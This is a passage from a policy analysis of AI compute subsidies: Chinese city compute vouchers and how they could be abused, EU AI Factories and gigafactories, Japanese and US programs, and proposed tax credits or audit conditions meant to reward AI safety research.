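| Open-source projects | 20% | 1 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| Newly registered models | 10% | 300,000 yuan | 3 million yuan |

A recipient that uses more computing time than its voucher covers pays full price for each extra hour, so the voucher lowers its total bill but gives it no reason to rent more. Even the largest award, about $4 million, is slightly less than the cost of putting one NVL72 rack into service. The vouchers may matter a great deal to a small laboratory, but they are too small to influence a frontier training run.

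Shenzhen's 2024 AI policy allows up to 500 million yuan of vouchers a year, enough for 50 awards at the current maximum of 10 million. The city pays up to half of a computing bill, or 60 percent for companies less than a year old.

### One voucher from contract to payment

Suppose an established Shenzhen company wants to train a model and expects to spend 8 million yuan on computing. To use the city's training vouchers, it must rent from a provider on the city's register. 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* requires providers joining the register to have a telecommunications license, a system that logs usage, and at least 300 petaFLOPS of capacity, or roughly 300 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second.

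The company signs the contract and submits it to the city's science and technology bureau (深圳市科技创新局). Under the bureau's application rules, *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南*, it can request a voucher for half the contract's value, which is 4 million yuan. It then trains its model, and the final bill comes to 7 million. The company transfers 3.5 million to the provider and uses the voucher for the rest.

The provider must then recover that 3.5 million from the city. The redemption rules, 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南*, require it to submit the invoice, proof of the company's bank transfer, records of the service, results from the training and audited accounts, and to agree to an audit of the computing. The bureau commissions an outside check, publishes the proposed award for comment and then pays the provider. This should take 60 working days, excluding some steps. Until it is paid, the provider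 is owed half the bill, so it has a reason to check that its customer qualifies, but also to help a weak claim succeed.

A provider and its customer could collude to inflate the bill. If they priced 7 million yuan of computing at 14 million, the customer would pay 7 million, the full real price, and the city would pay the provider another 7 million, which the two could share through a hidden rebate. The customer's bank transfer would be genuine, so a reviewer would have to notice that the price was inflated. Shenzhen requires providers to have a list of charges, and Beijing's city voucher requires a unit price in line with the market. The market-price test is harder to apply when rents for some chips can double within a year.

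Related companies could exploit the voucher without inflating anything. If the user owned the provider, the user's payment would stay within the group, and the city would pay the group 3.5 million yuan for computing the group might have used anyway. Shenzhen therefore excludes companies linked by investment or control. Beijing's city voucher is stricter and rules out any shared ownership, overlap of directors or senior managers, or agreement to share revenue or risk.

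Two unrelated cloud companies could rent computing time from each other and both claim vouchers. Shenzhen prevents this by barring a company from being both a registered provider and a voucher recipient, according to its screening checklist, *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点* (深圳市科技创新局). But a provider could also return money to a customer by buying unneeded software from it. To detect this, an auditor would need to see payments between the two companies that are unrelated to the voucher.

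The company could resell its computing time. It pays 3.5 million yuan for hours worth 7 million, so it could sell them for 5 million and keep 1.5 million. The provider's logs would show only the company's account, which is a general weakness of cloud records. Shenzhen makes resale harder by requiring training results, although a company could submit results from another project. The Beijing zone's computing guide does not explicitly ban resale, but the zone requires computing recipients to train or apply models, which may rule it out indirectly. The zone's rules for a voucher that pays for AI models, 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, forbid both resale and subletting.

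The limit on combining subsidies is clearer. In Beijing's city program, national, city and district support together cannot exceed half the approved cost of a contract. A company that breaks its commitments must return the whole award within six months of a demand.

### Evidence of abuse and idle machines

All of these schemes are inferences from the rules, not reported cases. The annual audit report presented to Shenzhen's legislators in August 2026, 深圳市审计局's *深圳市2025年度本级预算执行和其他财政收支审计工作报告* (2026), does not mention computing vouchers. It summarizes selected findings, so the omission does not show that auditors examined the vouchers and found no problems.

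The same auditor did find that officials on two public construction projects had failed to detect payments for subcontracted work that never took place and altered purchase invoices, involving 24 million yuan in total. The Beijing zone requires a special value-added tax invoice, which officials can compare with the tax authority's copy. That comparison would expose an altered invoice but not a genuine one for an inflated price.

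Caixin's *Widespread Abuse Found in China’s Consumer Goods Subsidies* (2025) describes local audits that found millions of yuan in improper claims for consumer goods subsidies. These subsidies cover far more purchases than a computing voucher does, so the audits are weak evidence of a voucher's error rate.

Some Chinese data centers ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity after a building boom, and the vouchers were partly meant to fill them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* attributes the unused capacity to competition between local governments and speculative construction under a national plan to serve eastern cities from data centers in the west.

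A voucher costs society less when it is used on idle machines, because an extra hour of computing uses little more than electricity. Spare capacity also helps users keep more of the benefit. But the public may pay twice, first to encourage companies to build capacity and then to find customers for it.

Chinese local governments use computing vouchers to compete for investment, much as US states use tax breaks. Langfang, a city near Beijing, proposed in September 2026 to pay half of computing costs from a budget of 10 million yuan a year. SMM's *Langfang NDRC solicited public comments on September 4* (2026) compares the plan with vouchers in Heilongjiang and Guizhou and predicts that regions will compete for investment.

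### Europe's AI Factories and gigafactories

The European Union's AI Factories give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers and technical help. EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, oversees 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller support sites, which help start-ups and small companies for free. Eligible users apply for access and receive computing time instead of cash, so they have no cloud bill to inflate. They could still misuse the hours, but the public operator has its own records of their jobs.

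The AI Factory network is only partly in operation. Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026) cites Romania's AI Factory, a project that runs from September 2026 to August 2029. A Romanian start-up that needs computing time this winter may have to apply in another country.

Each gigafactory needs at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as today's most powerful AI Factories, and Germany's research ministry describes sites with more than 100,000, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). EuroHPC opened a call for up to seven gigafactories in July 2026. Bids for the larger sites were due on December 3, and bids for medium-sized sites are due on February 4, 2027. EuroHPC expects to select the winners early that year and wants the sites to operate within 18 months.

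Private consortia will build and run the gigafactories, while EuroHPC and national governments buy access time. The public money therefore works as an advance order from a large customer and helps the builders raise the rest of the funding. As in the earlier example of a research-time auction, governments have to check that they receive the hours. They also have to find users for them.

A long commitment also exposes governments to falling prices. If a government reserves 50 million GPU-hours a year at €3 each and the market price drops to €2, it overpays by €50 million a year. The Dutch government declined to join, partly because it did not want to commit to a large advance reservation and partly because it had no room in its budget, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which draws on reporting by Politico.

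The EU's AI gigafactory plan calls for up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors, with the public share limited to 35 percent. Actual commitments are smaller. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put them at about €1 billion in July. Politico, citing a European Commission document, reported about €3 billion in pledges from 18 of the 27 member states. The two figures may cover different kinds of commitment.

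Even the higher figure would not cover the whole plan. National commitments must at least equal the EU's contribution, so pledges of €3 billion allow at most €6 billion of public money. Much of the EU's share also depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. A fixed budget protects taxpayers from an overrun, but companies may plan around money that governments have not yet committed.

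### Japan's hardware grants and American research time

Under an economic security law passed in 2022, Japan's economy ministry approves cloud companies' investment plans and pays part of the cost of their AI hardware. In April 2024 it approved up to 50.1 billion yen for Sakura Internet, about half of the company's planned investment. Officials can check such a grant by counting chips, but the count does not show whether Sakura passes the benefit on to its customers. A separate program, GENIAC, helps selected AI model developers with their computing costs.

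The United States began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. Researchers and teachers submit proposals, and successful applicants receive time on public supercomputers or credits donated by technology companies, rather than reimbursement. The main decision therefore comes before any computing takes place, and a reviewer can judge whether a project is worthwhile research, which a cloud invoice does not show. Donated credits cost the government little, but they let companies introduce researchers to services the researchers may later have to pay for.

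The table compares these programs.

| Program | Who chooses | What the support covers | Main proof | When support arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing zone voucher | Zone officials, with outside experts | 30% of GPU rental | Contract, tax invoice, bank record and signed-off usage bill | After use |
| Beijing city voucher | City officials | 10% to 50% of rental | Contract, invoice or payment record, and usage records | After use |
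| Shenzhen voucher | City science bureau | Up to 50% of a rental bill, or 60% for new companies | Contract, then invoice, bank record and training results | After the provider completes the service |
| EU AI Factories | Public operators and EuroHPC | Computing time and technical help | Application for access | When the user gets access |
| EU gigafactories | EuroHPC selects the builders | Access time at private sites | Competitive bid, then delivery of capacity | Depends on contracts still to come |
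| Japan's cloud grants | Economy ministry | Part of the cost of hardware | Investment plan | After the ministry approves the plan |
| US research pilot | Proposal reviewers | Computing time or donated credits | Research proposal | After approval |

### Budgets, caps and choosing winners

The usual argument for grants is that their cost is known in advance, while the cost of a tax break depends on how much is claimed by everyone who meets the conditions. The voucher programs mostly fit this description. The Beijing zone would still have 100 million yuan a year to spend if applications doubled, whereas Virginia would forgo twice as much tax if companies doubled their purchases.

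Voucher budgets and limits can grow, however, although officials in Hangzhou and Shenzhen had to decide on the increases. Hangzhou raised its annual voucher total to 250 million yuan in July 2024, under 杭州市人民政府办公厅's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024). Shenzhen's limit per recipient was 3 million yuan that year, according to 深圳市科技创新局's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南*, and is now more than three times as high.

A direct payment can be as open-ended as a tax break. From 2012, Northern Ireland paid businesses for each unit of heat they produced from renewable fuel. For some boilers, the rate exceeded the cost of the fuel. The program had no effective limit on total payments, and officials at one point projected an overspend of £490 million over twenty years. A voucher program that covered half of every AI company's cloud bill, with no cap on total spending, would carry the same risk.

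Tax credits can have a budget, too. In 2009 Congress limited a credit for clean energy factories, section 48C, to $2.3 billion. The cap controlled the cost, but federal officials had to choose among applicants, and they selected 183 projects. The cost to the budget therefore depends on the cap, not on whether the money goes out as a grant or a credit.

Officials can favor particular companies through the eligibility rules as well as through individual awards. In 2025, two of Beijing's city tracks required at least 80 million yuan of computing, according to 北京市经济和信息化局's *算力券补贴申报说明*. One of them was for platforms that processed at least a trillion tokens a day, which few companies can have met. The 2026 rules dropped that track and reduced the highest minimum to 20 million yuan. The open-source track spares small developers much of the paperwork because cloud companies and other platforms submit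 their usage records for them. However, some of those platforms sell the computing, so they stand to gain from exaggerated records.

A voucher may pay for computing that a company would have bought anyway, even if the program has a budget and chooses recipients carefully. The Beijing zone took applications from August 31 to September 20, 2026, for machines that companies had rented between January and June. Because the program repeats, some companies may have rented more in expectation of the payment, but others would have spent the same amount without it. Shenzhen also asks for a signed contract before it grants a voucher. Paying after use makes the invoice easier to check, but it rewards decisions that companies have already made.

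Higher subsidy rates raise the city's cost for each additional yuan of computing. If 30 percent of the subsidized computing would not have been bought without the voucher, a 30 percent voucher costs the city one yuan for each additional yuan of computing, and a 50 percent voucher costs 1.67 yuan. The cap limits how much a city can lose in total, but not how much it pays for each additional hour.

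A city could instead approve a voucher based on a price quotation, before the company signs a contract, and still pay only after use. EU State aid rules similarly generally require companies to apply before work on a project starts. The date of an application is easy to verify, but a company can still apply for help with a project it intends to carry out anyway.

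## Tax credits conditional on safety or security work

A government could give AI developers a tax credit for safety research, or limit an existing tax benefit for compute to developers that pass a safety audit. No legislature appears to have enacted either. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists no safety credit among the state AI laws enacted by August, though it has no category for tax. The closest federal bill, described in FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*, would give companies a 30 percent credit for training employees to use AI. The evidence therefore consists of proposals and economic models, and only one of those models examines the price of computing.

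### The proposals

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), the law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel argue that developers keep the rewards of powerful AI while the public bears much of the risk. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki describes the four parts of their proposal in a review. Developers would get a credit for safety research, such as testing models against attacks or making their decisions easier to understand. Businesses and consumers would get a credit for buying AI products that meet recognized safety standards. Companies that fell short would pay higher taxes, and a company whose system caused a serious failure would have to return earlier tax benefits. The government would spend the penalties on independent safety research and better tests.

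The abstract of the published version, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026), no longer mentions escalating penalties, but it keeps the recapture of benefits from unsafe developers. Recapture gives a company a reason to care about results as well as spending. However, under recapture a developer can lose no more than the benefit it received, however much damage its system does. Recapture is also an unreliable way to fund research, because it brings in nothing in years without failures.

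The model for the research credit is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies, partly through a tax credit, for developing treatments for rare diseases. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) says the act created a category of drugs that the market had abandoned. The act also gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the hundreds of approvals that followed don't show what the tax credit achieved alone. A drug company also has to satisfy a regulator that its product works, and Eyal and Arbel acknowledge that AI safety research has no comparable endpoint.

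The buyer's credit, such as Arbel's example of a 10 percent credit on each token from a certified model, has a different weakness. If every leading model were certified, it would become a general subsidy for using AI, and developers could take part of it by raising prices. The credit would do more if only some models qualified. Arbel's main argument for it is that it would also reach foreign developers, much as US tax advantages for efficient appliances led manufacturers in Korea and elsewhere to redesign their products.

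*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a March 2025 memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent credit for research in eight areas, from security and alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values) to fairness and human-AI collaboration. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the previous year, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of its models. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, which would expire after ten years. The group wanted Congress to include it in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress passed the package in July without it.

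The group's longer explanation leaves the size of the benefit unclear. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel imagines a developer with $1 billion of profit that spends $40 million on qualifying research. The developer excludes 25 percent of that spending, or $10 million, from its taxable income. At a 21 percent tax rate, this saves $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of the research spending. An ordinary 25 percent credit would save $10 million. Haykel suggests that developers without a profit could receive the credit in cash or sell it to another company.

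### The case for incentives over mandates

Arbel calls such measures "catalytic regulation", a category that also includes government purchasing preferences and public awards for safety research. His case is partly political. He argues that American politicians see AI as a race with China and resist mandates, whereas a tax credit does not require anyone to vote for restrictions on US companies.

That premise looks weaker now than when he wrote in April 2026. By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government require developers to prove they had taken reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds support in both parties for mandatory risk plans. But Congress has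 passed none of these bills, and the firm considers their prospects uncertain under divided government, so a credit may still be easier to enact.

Arbel also argues that incentives would make later mandates better. Nobody yet knows exactly what a law should require of a frontier developer, and subsidized research could produce the tests and working practices that legislators need. This argument holds whichever party is in power, but it is a stronger case for subsidizing research that others can use than for subsidizing a company's private testing.

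### How cheaper computing affects safety

An ordinary compute subsidy lowers the cost of both making AI safer and making it more powerful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines which effect is larger. In its model, rival developers buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

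Performance p and safety s depend on computing as follows:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing a developer devotes to performance and to safety. B and A measure how productive that computing is, and β and α measure how quickly the results improve with more of it. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. The variable s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

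Substituting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A / B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ).

If a developer multiplies both amounts of computing by c, the system's safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). More computing therefore makes it safer only if α is greater than θβ.

For example, suppose two identical developers each have α = β = 0.5 and s = 9. If either can cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Now suppose a subsidy leads both to double the computing they use for performance and for safety. If θ is 0.5, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to about 84 percent. If θ is 1.5, it falls to 78 percent. In practice the developers would also change how they divide their computing, but Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition determines whether a lower price makes identical rivals safer.

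Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so a legislature can't use the model to predict whether a sales tax exemption raises or lowers the risk. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved with size at similar rates. That is mildly encouraging, but the study tested for harmless answers in a chat, which is very different from avoiding a disaster.

#### Choosing which developer to subsidize

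A government could instead subsidize only one developer. In the model, a large enough discount brings the chance of a disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can use its cheap computing for safety. A smaller discount can increase the danger, because rivals may cut corners on safety to keep up. The result for large discounts assumes that developers care about performance only as a way to win. A company that wanted advanced AI as soon as possible might keep rushing even without rivals. The policy would also give one company a near-monopoly, and the model leaves out the resulting harm.

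Subsidizing the more careful developer helps only in some cases. Suppose the more careful developer is the one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and the rival thinks safety is almost free, it is better to subsidize the careful developer. If their beliefs are closer together, subsidizing the rival can be safer. If every developer can cause a disaster, the careful developer may not be the better choice even when their beliefs differ widely.

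Suppose instead that being careful means expecting a disaster to do more harm. In many cases it is then safer to subsidize the less careful developer. That developer feels less pressure to rush when it gets the discount, and the careful developer keeps up most of its safety effort anyway. Giving the discount to the careful developer pressures its rival to cut corners.

The researchers solved the model numerically for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in all of them, but they did not prove these claims. The model also has only one round, and developers cannot enter or leave the race.

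Jensen's summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit is "probably much better". An ordinary discount lets a developer spend all its extra computing on performance. With an audit condition, the developer loses money if it neglects safety, and the government doesn't have to guess which company is careful. But the paper does not model audits, so it does not estimate how accurate they would need to be.

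*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) does include audits, in a market where businesses pay to use a developer's AI model. Audits and fines increase safety investment without public money, but they reduce profits and might slow AI adoption. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, at public expense. Competition between the businesses generally improves safety in this model, because they bear some of the cost of unsafe AI and will pay more for a safer product. In Jensen and colleagues' model, competition between developers tends to make AI less safe. Both results can hold if customers pay for reliability but not for protecting other people. A government would then get the most from subsidizing work that customers won't pay for, such as preventing an AI model from helping someone else make a weapon.

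### Moving $100 million into a safety account

Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on safety research and $100 million on ordinary product testing, such as checking that an update doesn't crash. If it reclassifies the testing as safety work and changes nothing else, its reported safety spending rises to $300 million, and a plain 25 percent credit rises from $50 million to $75 million a year.

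If the credit covers only spending above last year's, the developer gains $25 million once, because the $300 million becomes the base for the following year. This limits the cost of relabeling, but a company that spends a steady $200 million a year on real research gets nothing, while one that alternates between $100 million and $300 million, with the same average, collects $50 million every second year. The relabeling developer could also collect the credit every second year by moving its testing out of the safety account one year and back in the next.

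A credit for increases also gives a growing company little reason to do more. If it spends an extra dollar on safety this year, it receives 25 cents, but next year's base is a dollar higher, so it loses 25 cents then. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the gain is

25 − 25/1.08 ≈ 1.9 cents.

The effective rate is therefore about 2 percent instead of 25.

The memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation could also mean that a company must exceed last year's spending to qualify but then receives the credit on the whole amount. Haykel's example suggests this reading because it applies the 25 percent rate to all $40 million of the developer's research. The table compares the three versions over the ten-year life of the proposed credit, with the developer doing the same $200 million of safety research each year in every version.

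| Version | Honest accounts | Relabels $100 million at once | Times its relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all safety spending | $500 million | $750 million | $750 million |
| 25% of the increase over last year | $0 | $25 million | $125 million |
| 25% of all safety spending, if it exceeds last year's | $0 | $75 million | $739 million |

In the last row, the developer relabels $91 million in the first year and another $1 million in each of the next nine, so its reported spending rises every year. This design is the worst of the three because the developer collects almost as much as it would under the plain credit, while an honest company with steady spending gets nothing.

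Congress could instead use a fixed base, such as a company's average spending in the three years before the law. A company that permanently increased its research would then earn the credit every year, but so would one that permanently relabeled other work as qualifying research.

The memo's broad categories would make relabeling easy. Designing a chatbot's interface, for example, could count as research on human-AI collaboration. Some work also serves both safety and commercial purposes, since training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell. British and Chinese companies have reported ordinary costs as research to obtain tax relief, and a safety credit would add a finer distinction between safety research and other research.

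The credit would also pay for safety research that companies already planned, unless it covered only increases. A company could stack it on the existing research credit, which it would complement under the memo's proposal. If experienced safety researchers are scarce, part of the money would go to higher salaries rather than more research.

Arbel accepts that it is hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. He replies that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational and could damage their reputation. This reasonably answers the fear that the credit would finance more powerful models, but it is less convincing about relabeling, because a developer could move existing tests to another account with little effort and gain $25 million. Bad publicity would deter relabeling only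 if outsiders could discover it. The memo's publication rule would help, since other researchers could see whether the work was serious, but a published paper doesn't show what the research cost.

Arbel has a better answer to the objection that rich companies don't need the money. He argues that the credit is meant to change how they divide resources, such as which team gets the next GPU cluster. He cites OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but, by his account, gave the team only 1 to 2 percent. When a company spends so little on safety, even a large proportional increase is cheap to subsidize. It is uncertain whether a 25 percent credit could produce such an increase. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe, which suggests they expect far higher returns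 from capability.

Eyal and Arbel also argue that waiting for perfect measures of safety would only favor capability research. According to Narotzki, they would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine the categories later. Payments to independent testing companies would be the easiest to verify, because an outside party could confirm the price and the work. The developer's own salaries and computing would be much harder to check.

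### Who would certify the work

The memo would allow, but not require, the IRS to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. Eyal and Arbel would rely on the IRS's experience with research claims, along with detailed documentation and industry benchmarks. That experience may not be enough, as Narotzki reports that Eyal and Arbel expect tax officials to need retraining or outside experts. Benchmarks are also a poor guide to safety because, as Arbel notes, scores on many of them rise as models become more capable, even without extra safety work by the developer.

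Outside experts are scarce. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. A certifier that hires from a developer, or hopes to sell it other services, may hesitate to reject the developer's claim.

AI safety bills written for other purposes could create a group of certifiers. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit to review by independent verification organizations (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A separate bill proposed by Anthropic would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the developer could pay them as long as this did not affect their independence. That condition would be harder to meet if the evaluator's decision also determined a large tax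 benefit. The government could avoid the problem by charging every claimant a fee and assigning the evaluator itself.

The credit would also need rules for who may evaluate. An article in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that an existing federal scheme has no established criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" it relies on. The article proposes that NIST publish criteria and that federally funded research centers assess the standards for evaluating frontier AI. These centers depend less on developers for income than private auditors do, though they would compete for the same few experts.

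### Withholding a compute benefit

A government could deny a compute benefit to any developer that fails an audit, instead of subsidizing safety spending. A developer would gain nothing by reclassifying $100 million of testing as safety spending, because the benefit would depend on the audit result. If the benefit already existed, this condition would cost the government nothing beyond the audits.

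U.S. Senator Warner's proposed *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* is a partial precedent. To keep immediate expensing, a data center would need a gold or platinum LEED certificate, which is an environmental rating, ARLnow reports. LEED certification applies established standards to a building that the owner controls, whereas a safety audit would examine the developer's models and practices, for which no equivalent standard exists.

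If a developer that rents its computing failed an audit, the cloud company that owned the racks would lose the deduction. The law could require cloud companies to report which developers rent their machines, and a cloud company could write a higher rent into the contract in case its tenant failed. The owner may also take the deduction years before a developer uses the racks to train a model that fails the audit, so the government would have to reclaim the benefit with interest.

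The tax benefits are substantial for a frontier developer but may not be decisive. Expensing is worth about $260 million on a $10 billion purchase of chips, five times the plain credit on $200 million of safety research. But a $10 billion AI data center that earns back its cost in a year, as Carpinelli and colleagues estimated for late 2025, brings in about $27 million a day. If passing the audit kept the machines idle for more than ten days, the owner would do better to give up the benefit. The threat of losing expensing would therefore work better for precautions that cost money than for those that delay a release.

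A pass-or-fail rule gives a developer that expects to fail no reason to improve, and officials may hesitate to fail a company that many others depend on. Reducing the benefit in steps would help with both problems, but auditors would have to make finer judgments.

The Tax Foundation opposes denying expensing to AI data centers because, it argues, this would complicate the tax code, draw arbitrary lines between companies and possibly drive investment abroad. The first two objections would apply even more strongly to a rule that made expensing depend on a safety audit. Wyden (2026) proposes fully repealing expensing for new data centers, which would leave no immediate deduction to withhold, although Congress could restore the deduction for data centers whose users pass an audit.

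A deposit would work even without an existing benefit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) suggests that a developer could pay a deposit to a public body and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The government would not have to decide which spending counted as safety research, but it would have to define a safety problem. The developer would also have a reason to hide any problem until the period ended. Nor would a deposit give warning of a rare disaster, since a dangerous model could go years without causing harm and its developer would get the money back.
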